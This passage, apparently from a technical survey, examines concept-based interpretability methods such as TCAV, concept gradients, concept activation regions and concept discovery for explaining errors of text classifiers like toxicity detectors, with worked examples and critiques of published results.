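*E-TCAV* proves that if everything after the chosen layer is linear, the direction score must be either 0 or 1. In that case, the logit of a text with representation r is h(r) = w · r + b, where w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. The gradient is w for every text, so the sensitivity is always w · v. If all four texts in the earlier table had the gradient (2, 1), each would have a sensitivity of 2.0. The direction score would be 1 and the magnitude score 2.0, and adding more texts would not change either score.

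This is a serious limitation for explaining errors because false positives, false negatives and correct predictions would all have the same sensitivity to "insult", so the result could not show why the detector got one comment wrong and another right. Using the probability p instead of the logit would not help. It multiplies each sensitivity by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the sensitivities would differ only because some texts have probabilities closer to 0.5 than others.

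RoBERTa's usual classification head is not exactly linear because it contains a hidden layer with the tanh function, which is almost linear near zero and flattens out for large values. Even so, some published scores look like those of a linear head. In the 2023 study, two of the three classifiers had a direction score of exactly 1, with a standard deviation of 0, for descriptions of protected groups in negative emotion words. In those two classifiers, every CAV for this concept raised the logit of all 2,000 tweets.

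The random concepts for these two classifiers had an average score of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which is close to the maximum of 0.46 for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. This suggests that most random CAVs scored close to 0 or close to 1. The 0.7 would then mean that about 70% of the random CAVs happened to point towards "abusive", not that a typical one raised the logit of 70% of the tweets.

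A score of exactly 1 from such a classifier is therefore weaker evidence than it appears. It shows that the CAV points towards the abusive side of the head, and testing 2,000 tweets adds almost no further evidence. The score does not show that the concept has a large effect or determines the label.

In contrast, the third classifier, trained on Civil Comments, scored 0.67 for the same concept with a standard deviation of only 0.05, so a typical CAV raised the logit for about two-thirds of the tweets. Analysts can check how linear their own classifier is by comparing the gradients of different texts. If the gradients at a layer are nearly identical, the sensitivities at that layer will not help explain individual errors.

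### Choosing a layer

Using an earlier layer leaves more non-linear processing between the representation and the logit, so sensitivities can differ more from text to text. The choice of layer may also change the results. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) calls two CAVs from different layers consistent if moving any input's representation along the earlier CAV shifts its representation in the later layer by exactly the later CAV. Non-linear layers generally shift different inputs in different ways, so no single later CAV can match all the shifts. The paper reports such inconsistencies in image classifiers and recommends creating CAVs at several layers.

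Differences between layers may be informative. In "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting", an early layer might represent the harsh word before later layers combine it with the objection. A strong response in the early layer and a weak one in later layers would then suggest that the detector uses the context.

*E-TCAV* instead recommends using the last layer before the output as a stand-in for the four layers before it. This is fast because a linear head reduces the calculation to one dot product. In tests on five datasets, including toxic Wikipedia comments, agreement between these layers was mostly above 0.75. Agreement here is 1 minus the difference between two layers' direction scores, averaged over the concepts. Pairs of random numbers between 0 and 1 would average 0.67 on this measure, so 0.75 is less impressive than it sounds. Two layers with scores of 0.6 and 0.4 would have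 an agreement of 0.8 even though the scores imply opposite directions of influence. The shortcut also removes the differences between texts that an error analysis needs.

*GCAV* (2025) makes a concept's TCAV scores agree across layers by constructing one global vector for the concept. A trained decoder converts this vector into one for each layer, and the scores are then calculated as in standard TCAV. They are easier to report, but they agree partly because the layer vectors all come from the same global vector, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the layers use the concept in the same way.

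A CAV at any layer may also represent concepts other than the one it is named for. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and give the example of a "striped" vector that also represents "red". Many insults contain profanity, so an "insult" CAV may partly measure the detector's response to profanity. Comparing the "insult" and "profanity" CAVs can reveal this, since the CAVs of entangled concepts often point in similar directions.

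Different comparison texts can help to separate such concepts. Kim and colleagues describe relative CAVs, which come from a separator trained on two concepts. If an abuse detector wrongly flags people who condemn abuse, an analyst could train a separator to distinguish insults aimed at someone from insults quoted to criticise them. If the logit hardly changed along the resulting direction, the detector would be making little use of this distinction, which could explain the false positives.

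### Making the scores more stable

Several recent methods replace the separator with averages but, unlike the 2022 method for RoBERTa, also use the comparison texts. PatternCAV subtracts the average representation of the comparison texts from that of the concept texts. *FastCAV* (2025) instead subtracts the average representation of all the texts. SignalCAV, which *E-TCAV* uses, calculates how each number in the representation varies with the concept label. For yes-or-no labels, the three methods produce vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length. Direction scores are therefore identical, and so are magnitude scores if the analyst scales each CAV to length 1.

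Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied how much CAVs change with the choice of random examples. Their experiments covered images, tables, text, and combinations of images and text. For text, they used a BERT classifier of film reviews and a small language model, with lists of adjectives as concepts. In all these settings, the variance of the CAV was roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples. On tabular data, computing CAVs by subtracting averages gave the most stable results for a given amount of computing time.

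Adding random examples often did not make the direction score more stable, because the score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity. If a text's true sensitivity is zero, about half of all CAVs will give it a positive value and half a negative one, however many random examples are used. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs, each with a modest number of random examples. Averaging the scores of ten independent runs reduces the variance to a tenth.

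Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue in *α-TCAV* against dividing the examples among several CAVs. Suppose a text's true sensitivity is positive and twice the standard error of the estimate from a CAV based on all the examples. That CAV will give the correct sign about 98% of the time. Dividing the examples among 16 CAVs makes each one four times as noisy, so each gives the correct sign only about 69% of the time. The average of their scores is more stable but closer to the neutral value of 0.5.

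Schnoor and colleagues use all the examples to compute one CAV. They replace each yes-or-no vote with a probability, which they calculate by dividing the sensitivity by its standard error and converting the result with the normal distribution. If the standard error were 1 for each of the four texts in the earlier table, their votes would be 0.98, 0.16, 0.76 and 0.58, and the score would be 0.62 instead of 0.75. Text D would count as nearly neutral. Another setting reproduces the average score of repeated runs with about a third less variance. These results assume that the sensitivities follow a normal distribution, and the researchers' tests on bird photographs do not show how well this holds for text classifiers.

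The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different ways of dividing the examples. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the same concept examples in every run and divide only the random ones, which are easy to collect, so an analyst can add more to keep each CAV precise. Schnoor and colleagues consider dividing the concept examples too. Dividing only 100 hand-picked texts would leave very few for each CAV, so in that case Schnoor and colleagues' single-CAV method looks like the better choice.

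Walker proposes a different vector, built from pairs of examples on either side of the boundary between two concepts. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, this vector almost always raised the target digit's logit more than an ordinary CAV did. Walker takes this as a sign that the vector better represents the relationship between the concepts. But a logit rises fastest along its gradient, whatever the concept, so the larger effect could also mean that the vector is closer to the gradient and further from the concept.

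### CAVs from a sparse autoencoder

A layer may represent many properties in overlapping directions, which makes it hard to find a CAV that isolates one of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that converts each representation into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original from that list. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) tested whether SAEs give better CAVs. They trained a linear separator on the SAE's features, then used the SAE's decoder to map the resulting vector back into the original space, where they could compare it with the gradient as usual.

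One study examined two systems that grade spoken English tests. One uses BERT to grade transcripts, and the other uses the speech model Whisper to process both the audio and the transcript. The study measures a concept's influence as 1 minus the cosine between its concept activation vector (CAV) and the gradient of the grade. A value of 1 means that the concept has no influence, and a value below 1 means that it raises the grade.

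The SAE made concepts easier to detect but often weakened their measured influence. In the BERT grader's last hidden layer, which has only 20 numbers, an ordinary CAV for speakers whose first language was Dutch gave 0.52. The SAE-based CAV gave 0.92, which is close to no influence. In a Whisper layer with 2,048 numbers, both gave 0.96. Labroo and colleagues point out that an SAE is trained to reconstruct the representation, and this training doesn't favor preserving the directions that matter most for the grade. They suggest training SAEs to preserve the grader's output too.

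The improvement in detection may be overstated, because Labroo and colleagues measured it on the same 1,657 speakers they used to train the separators. The SAEs also had three to four times as many features as the original layers had dimensions, and a separator with more features can fit its training examples better even when the labels are meaningless.

Comparisons between layers of different sizes need similar care, because random directions line up more closely in small spaces. The typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.04 in a layer with 600 numbers and 0.22 in one with 20. For the concept of reaching at least an elementary level of English, the BERT grader's value fell from 0.81 in a layer with 600 numbers to 0.46 in the layer with 20. The drop suggests a much stronger influence in the smaller layer, but relative to chance the influence was weaker there, at about two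 and a half times the typical cosine compared with about five times in the larger layer.

If an SAE-based CAV shows little influence from "insult" on a toxicity detector, "insult" could still be the cause of an error. Before ruling it out, an analyst should calculate an ordinary CAV at the same layer to check whether the SAE's reconstruction removed the influence.

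## Concept gradients for concepts that are not a single direction

A concept activation vector (CAV) represents a concept as one direction, which is the same for every text. Walker points out that this representation assumes that a flat boundary separates texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, and that a single vector captures most of the concept's meaning. Concept gradients (CG) avoid both assumptions by replacing the vector with a neural network that recognises the concept. The direction that stands for "insult" can then differ from one comment to another.

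### Concepts that no single direction captures

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, give the example of a network that recognises tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer is linear, so training pushes the network to place the four animals where flat boundaries can separate them. Training doesn't do this for stripes, because the training data has no labels for them. If tigers and zebras end up at opposite corners of a square, with lions and cows at the other two, no straight line can separate the striped animals from the plain ones.

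Sarcasm could cause the same problem in text. Suppose a layer represents the tone of a comment with one number and the event it describes with another, using 1 for positive and −1 for negative:

| Comment | Tone | Event | Sarcastic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great, another delay" | 1 | −1 | Yes |
| "What an awful friend, driving me to the airport at 4 a.m." | −1 | 1 | Yes |
| "Great, we won" | 1 | 1 | No |
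| "Awful, another delay" | −1 | −1 | No |

A straight boundary can classify at most three of these comments correctly. The average representation is (0, 0) for both the sarcastic and the sincere comments, so subtracting one average from the other gives no direction. The function −(tone × event) distinguishes them, since it equals 1 for the sarcastic comments and −1 for the sincere ones. It rises fastest in the direction (1, −1) at the first comment and in the opposite direction, (−1, 1), at the second.

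Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, so a flat boundary may work well enough. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared linear and non-linear concept classifiers on images and heartbeat recordings. They trained each on 200 examples with the concept and 200 without it, then tested it on new examples. The non-linear classifiers were more accurate, especially in later layers, which have fewer dimensions. But the gap depends on the network. In the second-to-last layer of one bird classifier, the non-linear concept classifier was 89% accurate and the linear one 87%.

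Some methods improve the CAV but still represent a concept as a single direction. *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024) describes A-CAV, which moves the examples away from the boundary before fitting linear classifiers and then averages the classifiers' directions. This may help when the two groups overlap slightly, but no single direction would work for the sarcasm example.

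### From the chain rule to a concept gradient

Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *Concept Gradient*. The same team published *Concept Gradients*, a revised version with new experiments (Bai, Yeh and colleagues, 2023). In both versions, the method estimates how much the target model's output changes when the concept changes slightly. The target model doesn't take the concept as an input, so the method has to use the representation that the target model and the concept model share.

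Let r be the representation of a text at the chosen layer, h(r) the "toxic" logit that the target model computes from it, and g(r) the score that the concept model computes for "insult". Suppose first that r is a single number. If the logit rises by 6 for each unit of r and the insult score rises by 3, the logit rises by 2 for each unit of the insult score. This is the chain rule from calculus:

dh/dg = h′(r) / g′(r), provided that g′(r) is not zero

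With more than one number in r, both derivatives become gradients, which are lists of numbers, and ordinary division no longer works. Bai and colleagues use the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, written †, which extends the idea of an inverse to matrices that don't have one:

CG(r) = ∇g(r)† ∇h(r)

For several concepts and classes, the result is a table with one row per concept and one column per class. For a single concept and a single logit, the formula reduces to the dot product of the two gradients divided by the squared length of the concept gradient:

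CG(r) = (∇g(r) · ∇h(r)) / ‖∇g(r)‖²

If the logit depended on the representation only through the insult score, the target gradient would be a multiple of the concept gradient, and CG would equal that multiple, which is the rate of change the analyst wants. But a toxicity detector's logit also depends on other properties of a text, so its rate of change with the insult score depends on what else changes with it.

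### Why CG uses the smallest change

Suppose that for one comment the concept gradient is (3, 4) and the target gradient is (2, 1). If the gradients stay constant, a change of (a, b) in the representation raises the insult score by 3a + 4b and the logit by 2a + b. Infinitely many changes raise the insult score by exactly 1, and they have different effects on the logit:

| Change in the representation | Length of the change | Effect on the insult score | Effect on the "toxic" logit |
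|---|---|---|---|
| (0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 | +1 | +0.40 |
| (0, 0.25) | 0.25 | +1 | +0.25 |
| (0.33, 0) | 0.33 | +1 | +0.67 |
| (−1, 1) | 1.41 | +1 | −1.00 |

CG uses the shortest change, which points along the concept gradient. The formula gives (3 × 2 + 4 × 1)/(3² + 4²) = 10/25 = 0.4, as in the first row. Every other solution adds movement at right angles to the concept gradient. That movement leaves the insult score unchanged but can affect the logit.

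Bai and colleagues justify this choice with an image model whose output is colour minus shape, each measured by one number. Raising colour by 1 while leaving shape alone raises the output by 1. If shape also rises by 0.5, the output rises by only 0.5. The smallest change that raises colour by 1 leaves shape alone, so it shows the effect of colour by itself.

However, which change is smallest depends on how the layer represents the text. Suppose a second network multiplies the first number of the representation by ten, and its later weights compensate. The gradients for the same comment become (0.3, 4) and (0.2, 1), and CG falls from 0.40 to 0.25, although both networks make identical predictions. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that CG depends on the representation and leave developing a method that doesn't to future work.

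Entangled concepts are a problem for CG too, since the smallest change that raises the insult score may also raise the profanity score. Bai and colleagues present CG as closer to a causal measure than CAV, but note that it covers only small changes. To find the effect of removing an insult from a comment, an analyst has to remove it and run the model again.

### Comparing CG with CAV sensitivity

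If the CAV points in the same direction as the concept gradient (3, 4), its unit-length form is (0.6, 0.8), and the conceptual sensitivity is 2.0, as for text A in the TCAV example. The sensitivity is five times the CG of 0.4 because the two numbers have different units:

- A sensitivity of 2.0 means that the "toxic" logit rises by 2.0 per unit of distance along the concept direction.
- A CG of 0.4 means that the logit rises by 0.4 per unit of the insult score. Raising that score by 0.1 would raise the logit by about 0.04.

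The difference matters when an analyst ranks concepts. Bai and colleagues construct a small network with two inputs, x₀ and x₁, whose output is 0.1x₀ + x₁. Each input is also a concept, so the second concept has ten times the effect of the first. The network's hidden layer stores x₀ at a hundredth of its size and x₁ unchanged. At that layer, the target gradient is (10, 1), and the two methods rank the concepts in opposite orders:

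| Concept | Concept gradient at the hidden layer | CAV sensitivity | CG | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | (100, 0) | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| x₁ | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A small change in the hidden layer corresponds to a large change in x₀, so the CAV sensitivity makes x₀ look ten times as important as x₁. CG corrects for this by dividing by the squared length of the concept gradient.

This division changes the size of a score but never its sign. The global score of Bai and colleagues, like the usual TCAV score, is the share of inputs with a positive value, so the division can't affect it. If CG and TCAV give different global scores at the same layer, it must be because their concept directions differ.

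CG also depends on the scale of the concept model's scores. If a second concept model gave the same yes-or-no answers with scores half as large, the concept gradient would be (1.5, 2) and CG would double to 0.8. Using the concept's probability p instead of its logit divides CG by p(1 − p), so 0.4 becomes 1.6 at a probability of 0.5 and about 40 at 0.99. A comment that is almost certainly an insult could therefore get a very large score even if insults have only a modest effect on the detector. Using concept logits avoids this distortion, but a very small concept gradient can still inflate CG.

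### Training the concept model and choosing a layer

The concept model has to share a representation with the target model, so Bai and colleagues make it from a copy of the target model:

1. Copy the target model, give the copy an output for each concept, and freeze its existing layers.
2. Unfreeze the last layer, train it on texts with concept labels, and measure its accuracy on other labelled texts.
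3. Unfreeze the layer before it and train again. Continue backwards until the accuracy stops improving.
4. Calculate both gradients at the representation that enters the retrained layers. The layers before this point are identical in the two models.

Starting from a copy matters because a representation often contains redundant information. For example, a comment may express hostility through both an insult and a threat of violence. If the detector relies on the threat and a separately trained concept model relies on the insult, their gradients will point in different directions, and CG will underestimate the influence of hostility.

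Bai and colleagues tested this with bird classifiers. For each bird, they ranked visible attributes, such as wing colour, by CG and calculated recall@30, the share of the bird's recorded attributes that were among the top 30. Recall was 0.87 when Inception v3 was both the target and the concept model. It fell to 0.54 when the concept model was a ResNet50 and to 0.49 when it was a VGG16, both of which differ in design from Inception v3.

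The starting weights mattered too. When an Inception v3 concept model started from general image-recognition weights instead of a copy of the target model, its accuracy at predicting attributes fell only from 97% to 92%, but recall fell to 0.58. A concept model can therefore recognise a concept well but still poorly explain how the target model responds to it.

The choice of layer is a trade-off because retraining more layers helps the concept model recognise the concept but also lets it drift further from the target model. Bai and colleagues trained concept models with five random seeds and found that the gradients varied more when they retrained more layers. In the 2022 version, recall was generally highest where concept accuracy levelled off. The 2023 version reports the best results at the second-to-last layer and notes that retraining further back can improve concept accuracy without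 improving the attributions.

Retraining only a linear output layer defeats the purpose of CG, because the concept model is then linear and CG is just a rescaled CAV sensitivity. If the target model is also linear after the chosen layer, every text gets the same CG and the same CAV sensitivity. If only the concept model were non-linear after that layer, CG would differ between texts, but all the differences would come from the concept model. An error analysis therefore needs a layer followed by non-linear processing in both models.

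A more flexible concept model needs more examples to avoid overfitting, and it may find signs of the concept that the detector ignores. *Measuring the UnFaithfulness of Concept Based Explanations* (2026) reports a related problem in methods that discover concepts without labels. Some of these methods' apparent gains in faithfulness came from using overly complex models to connect the concepts to the output.

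### Why concepts are treated one at a time

The general formula can handle all concepts together, but Bai and colleagues recommend calculating CG separately for each one. They illustrate the difference with the output x₀ + x₁ and two overlapping concepts, A = x₀ and B = x₀ + 0.1x₁. CG is 1 for A and about 1.09 for B when calculated separately, but −9 for A and 10 for B when calculated jointly.

The score is negative because joint CG measures how the output changes when A rises and B stays the same. If x₀ rises by 1, x₁ has to fall by 10 to keep B constant, so the output falls by 9. For a toxicity detector, joint CG would measure the effect of making a comment more obscene without making it more insulting. If almost all obscene comments in the data are also insults, this change produces texts that hardly exist, and small errors in the concept model can greatly change the score.

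In the 2022 bird benchmark, recall@30 was 0.98 for separate scores and 0.31 for joint scores. In the 2023 version, the figures for individual images were 0.61 for separate scores and 0.35 for joint scores. The benchmark has 112 attributes, so a random ranking would have a recall@30 of about 0.27. Garg and colleagues also preferred separate scores in their toxicity study and suspected that correlations between concepts had weakened the joint scores.

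Despite these results, separate scores don't suit every purpose. When concepts are entangled, an analyst who assumes the scores measure independent causes may count the same influence twice.

### The synthetic test

Bai and colleagues first tested CG on a problem with a known answer. They generated two inputs between −1.65 and 1.65 and defined each concept as a sine function of one input:

- c₀ = sin(0.5388x₀)
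- c₁ = sin(0.9198x₁)
- y = 0.3633c₀ + 0.2271c₁

The correct attributions are the two weights in the last line, 0.3633 and 0.2271. The researchers trained a network with four hidden layers to predict y and two other networks to predict the concepts. The mean squared error was 0.0036 for CG and between 0.0347 and 0.0663 for CAVs at three layers. The root mean squared error was about 0.06 for CG and 0.19 for the best CAV.

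CG clearly recovered the weights better, but the test is weak evidence about concepts like stripes or sarcasm. Within the chosen range, each sine function always rises with its input, so a single direction can show where the concept increases. CAV sensitivity doesn't correct for how fast the concept increases, which varies. It measures change per unit of distance, so it would usually miss the correct weights even for a perfectly linear concept. CG's advantage in this test may therefore come largely from correcting for this rate.

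### The bird benchmark

The main benchmark uses about 11,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for attributes such as bill shape and eye colour. The two versions of the study give quite different recall@30 figures for Inception v3:

| Test | CG | CAV or TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 version | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 2023 version, individual images | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 2023 version, whole species | 0.79 | 0.62 |

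CG also did better with the two other network designs. However, an error analysis has to explain individual decisions, and for individual images CG's advantage in the 2023 results was only six percentage points with Inception v3.

A high recall shows that a method names attributes the bird has, which may not be the ones the classifier used. The two sets probably overlap, since the attributes help to distinguish species. But a program that listed the attributes it detected in the photograph, without using the classifier, might also score well. If a classifier identified a seabird from the water behind it, accurately listing the bird's wing attributes would still give a high recall.

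The benchmark can also penalise methods that measure something different. Bai and colleagues tried an earlier method that scores how sufficient each concept is for the prediction, and its recall was 0.10, well below chance. As they note, no single attribute is enough to identify a species, so a low sufficiency score can be correct even for an attribute that the bird has.

The results also give little support for the division that distinguishes CG from a plain dot product of the two gradients. In the 2022 version, recall was 0.9822 with the division and 0.9818 without it. In the 2023 version, recall for individual images was 0.612 with it and 0.601 without it. The whole-species results were necessarily identical because the species score counts only signs, which the division doesn't change. The improvement over TCAV therefore seems to come mainly from the retrained concept model. Bai and colleagues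 suggest that gradient lengths in trained networks rarely differ enough for the division to matter. That may not hold when an analyst compares concepts from separately trained models.

A medical example that doesn't use images gives mixed evidence for CG. Bai and colleagues trained models on the records of 1,700 heart attack patients and used complications as concepts to explain predicted deaths. CG gave chronic heart failure a score of 3.27, in line with its known dangers, while TCAV gave it −1.26. But CG gave myocardial rupture, which is usually fatal, only 1.62, and TCAV ranked it highest at 6.52. Even when a score agrees with medical knowledge, it doesn't prove that the model relied on that complication.

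### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar handle non-linear concepts without retraining a copy of the target model. They fit a support vector classifier, whose curved boundary can enclose several separate clusters of examples. The concept activation region is the part of the representation space on the concept's side of this boundary. In the sarcasm example, the region could include both sarcastic corners of the square.

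The TCAR score is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. If 60 of 100 toxic comments fall inside the "insult" region, the score is 0.6. On the bird data, TCAR scores correlated at 0.86 with the share of each species that people had labelled with the attribute, compared with 0.52 for TCAV scores.

That comparison favours TCAR because its score directly estimates how common a concept is in a class. The score doesn't account for the target model's output after the chosen layer, so it can't show whether the concept affects the decision, which TCAV is at least designed to measure. Bai and colleagues make a similar criticism and warn that TCAR may explain spurious correlations.

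Crabbé and van der Schaar also describe a version that does use the output. For each representation, they calculate a concept density: its average similarity to examples with the concept minus its average similarity to examples without it. The gradient of this density gives a local concept direction, and its dot product with the target gradient gives a sensitivity. This is the CG calculation without the division, using the density as the concept model. It takes less compute than retraining a network, but with the usual similarity function, the density flattens out far from the examples, so an unusual comment may get a sensitivity near zero regardless of how the detector responds to it.

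An error analysis could use both calculations. Suppose a detector flags a harmless comment about a disgusting meal. If the comment falls inside the "insult" region, the detector represents it much like an insult. A clearly positive local sensitivity would then suggest that this resemblance pushes the prediction towards "toxic".

The evidence for text is limited to a small experiment with a film review classifier. The concept was "positive adjective", and the examples were 90 sentences that contained one and 90 lines of poetry that didn't. The region classifier got 87% of 60 held-out sentences right. If the sentences with positive adjectives weren't also poetry, it may have learned partly to tell poetry from other writing.

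### Concept gradients on text

Garg and colleagues applied CG, which is rarely used on text, to a RoBERTa toxicity detector. They started the concept model from the detector's weights, froze the layers up to the eleventh and retrained the last one to recognise the five toxicity subtypes. The concept model's average accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression, a linear method. They take this as support for treating the concepts as non-linear.

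As a baseline for both figures, a program that always gave the more common answer for each subtype would be right about 72% of the time, judging from the training data. The gap between the two models is still substantial, but some of it may come from extra training, because RoBERTa could also adapt a layer to the concepts. A fairer test would train a linear and a non-linear classifier on the same fixed representations.

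The concept model also did worse on some concepts than the average suggests. It found only 52% of the threats and 53% of the identity attacks, compared with 98% of the sexually explicit comments. Bai and colleagues stress that the quality of CG depends heavily on how well the concept model captures the concept, so the scores for threats and identity attacks deserve less confidence than those for sexually explicit comments.

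The study also compares CG scores with CAV scores. For non-toxic comments that the detector misclassified, the average scores for "obscene" and "sexually explicit" were negative with CG and positive with CAV. Garg and colleagues suggest that the linear assumption behind CAVs caused the difference. But they had no independent measure of how much each concept influenced the detector, so it is unclear which method was right.

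## Concepts learned from data or built into the classifier

Concept activation vectors and concept gradients can only test concepts an analyst has already thought of. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) describes a classifier that sorts news reports into world, sports, business and technology news. It labelled a report on a US defeat in Olympic basketball as world news, apparently because the text contained "(AFP) AFP", the tag of the news agency Agence France-Presse. An analyst with a list of concepts such as "basketball" and "war" would not have found this cause.

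Discovery methods extract concepts from a trained classifier and name them afterwards. Concept bottlenecks are classifiers that compute every prediction from concept scores, so an analyst can see which scores produced an error.

### Extracting concepts from a trained classifier

Discovery methods usually follow four steps:

1. Run a large set of texts through the classifier and record the representations at a chosen layer.
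2. Look for recurring parts in the representations by clustering or factorising them.
3. Remove each part and measure how much the prediction changes.
4. Name each part by working out what the texts or words that contain it have in common.

Clustering assigns each representation to a single group, whereas factorisation describes it as a sum of parts, so one comment can contain both "insult" and "threat". COCKATIEL, a method by Jourdan and colleagues (2023), uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds representations only by adding parts.

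Suppose a layer represents each comment with three numbers, and factorisation gives the parts A = (2, 1, 0) and B = (0, 2, 1). A harmless comment with the representation (2, 3, 1) contains one unit of each. If the "toxic" logit is −0.5r₁ + r₂ + r₃ − 2, removing the parts one at a time gives these results:

| Representation | Logit | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 1), unchanged | 1 | 0.73 |
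| (0, 2, 1), without A | 1 | 0.73 |
| (2, 1, 0), without B | −2 | 0.12 |

The classifier flags the comment because of part B, and part A makes no difference. The analyst then reads other comments that contain a lot of B. If most of them complain about poor service, the classifier may be treating complaints as abuse. But "complaint" is only the analyst's interpretation, and the comments may also share a harsh tone.

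### Completeness

A set of discovered concepts may leave out something the classifier uses. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020) proposed a completeness score to measure this. They rebuild each representation from its concept scores alone, pass it through the rest of the classifier and compare the predictions with the true labels:

Completeness = (accuracy with rebuilt representations − chance accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

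If accuracy is 90% with the original classifier, 82% with the rebuilt representations and 50% with guessing, the completeness is (82 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.8. This means the concepts preserve 80% of the classifier's advantage over guessing.

This score is less useful for studying errors because it can be high even when the rebuilt representations don't reproduce the classifier's mistakes. If rebuilding corrected ten errors and caused ten new ones, completeness would be 1, but the concepts would not account for the ten original errors. Le Bail and colleagues instead use recovery accuracy, the share of texts whose predicted label stays the same after rebuilding.

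Even when recovery accuracy is high, many errors can remain unexplained. One of Le Bail and colleagues' classifiers, which uses the language model GPT-J to detect offensive tweets, mislabelled 18.3% of the test tweets. Rebuilding its representations from about 20 concepts changed 6.8% of the predicted labels. If all the changed predictions had originally been wrong, the concepts would have failed to reproduce more than a third of the errors. Analysts should therefore calculate recovery accuracy separately for the errors they want to explain.

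### HI-Concept: choosing concepts for their impact

A concept can be common in a class without affecting the classifier's predictions. *Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of reviews that call a film "a hot mess". Because "hot" often appears with "mess", a discovery method may find a "weather" concept in negative reviews, even if removing it would not change any predictions. The paper's method, HI-Concept, favours concepts whose removal changes the output.

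HI-Concept learns a set of vectors, ten in the main experiments, at the classifier's second-to-last layer. A concept's score is the dot product of its vector and the text's representation, or zero if the result is below a threshold. A small network rebuilds the representation from these scores, and the rest of the classifier makes a prediction from it. Training has several goals:

- The rebuilt representation should be close to the original and lead to the same prediction.
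- Each vector should resemble real examples and differ from the other vectors.
- Removing randomly chosen concepts should change the output as much as possible.

ConceptSHAP, the discovery method of Yeh and colleagues, does not reward impact in this way. Zhao and colleagues compared the two on news topics, measuring impact as the average change in recovery accuracy, in percentage points, when they removed one concept:

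| Classifier | Measure | ConceptSHAP | HI-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Recovery accuracy | 93.5% | 99.9% |
| BERT | Impact | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| Llama 7B | Recovery accuracy | 17.0% | 81.5% |
| Llama 7B | Impact | 2.8 | 27.8 |

The gap in impact for Llama is partly due to the gap in recovery accuracy. ConceptSHAP's concepts reproduced so few of the predictions that removing one could not make recovery much worse.

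HI-Concept's advantage for BERT also calls for caution, because its training rewards nearly the same thing the test measures. When Zhao and colleagues left out the reward for impact, recovery accuracy stayed at 99.9% but impact fell from 10.5 to 3.0. Two sets of concepts can therefore reproduce the same classifier's predictions equally well but differ greatly in how much each concept appears to matter, so a high impact score partly reflects how the method divided up the representation.

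Zhao and colleagues found that using about as many concepts as classes usually changed predictions the most, while using more concepts improved recovery accuracy. An analyst who chose the number that most changed a toxicity detector's predictions might get little more than one "toxic" and one "non-toxic" concept, which would not explain any errors.

The completeness figures in the same study do not seem to follow Yeh and colleagues' formula. Zhao and colleagues list a completeness of 21.04 for HI-Concept on a BERT classifier of film reviews, although HI-Concept recovered 93% of the classifier's predictions. The formula would give this figure only if BERT classified fewer than 60% of the reviews correctly, but the BERT classifier that Le Bail and colleagues trained on the same dataset reached 93.5% accuracy. Completeness figures from different studies may therefore not be comparable.

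### LACOAT: explaining one text through similar words

HI-Concept looks for concepts that matter across a dataset. LACOAT, which Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, introduced, explains one prediction at a time. It uses a word's representation to distinguish its possible meanings. "Trump", for example, can be a verb, a surname or part of a building's name, and a highlight doesn't show which of these the classifier has responded to. LACOAT works as follows:

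1. It clusters the representations of words in the training texts. For toxicity, Yu and colleagues used 9,000 comments and 600 clusters per layer, with up to 20 occurrences of each word. They also included the special token that represents each whole text.
2. For a new text, Integrated Gradients selects the highest-scoring tokens that together account for half of the total attribution.
3. A logistic regression classifier assigns the representation of each selected token to a cluster.
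4. ChatGPT summarises what the text has in common with the cluster.

Yu and colleagues did not tell ChatGPT which label the classifier had predicted. When they included the label, ChatGPT connected the text and the cluster to it whether or not the label was correct.

Step 3 can also choose the wrong cluster. In the last layer of the RoBERTa toxicity detector, the logistic regression chose the right cluster for 81% of held-out representations, and the right cluster was among its top five choices for 98%. An analyst could therefore look at several clusters before choosing an explanation.

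To test whether the clusters matter, the researchers subtracted a cluster's average representation from that of the text. This changed 46.4% of the toxicity detector's predicted labels, while subtracting random vectors of the same length changed only 0.13%. But random vectors are a weak baseline. In RoBERTa's last layer, 594 of the 600 clusters came almost entirely from toxic or almost entirely from non-toxic comments, so subtracting a toxic cluster's average removes much of what toxic comments have in common, whatever the cluster's theme. A random vector hardly affects the "toxic" direction. A stricter test would compare the cluster with other clusters from the same class.

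Earlier layers have more varied clusters. In RoBERTa's sixth layer, 521 of the 600 clusters mixed toxic and non-toxic comments, so they may preserve distinctions that the last layer has lost. Yu and colleagues found the last layer most informative because its clusters matched the predictions best. But when a text is misclassified as toxic, finding it in a cluster of toxic comments may add nothing to what the prediction already shows.

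In one LACOAT example, a toxicity detector flagged a harmless comment that used religious and cultural terms to express positive emotion. LACOAT matched the comment to a cluster with many insults and slurs, and ChatGPT's summary pointed to religion and culture. The researchers suggest that the detector had learned to associate these topics with toxicity. Replacing the religious terms with neutral ones would be a simple way to test this.

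### ClassifSAE: a sparse autoencoder for classification

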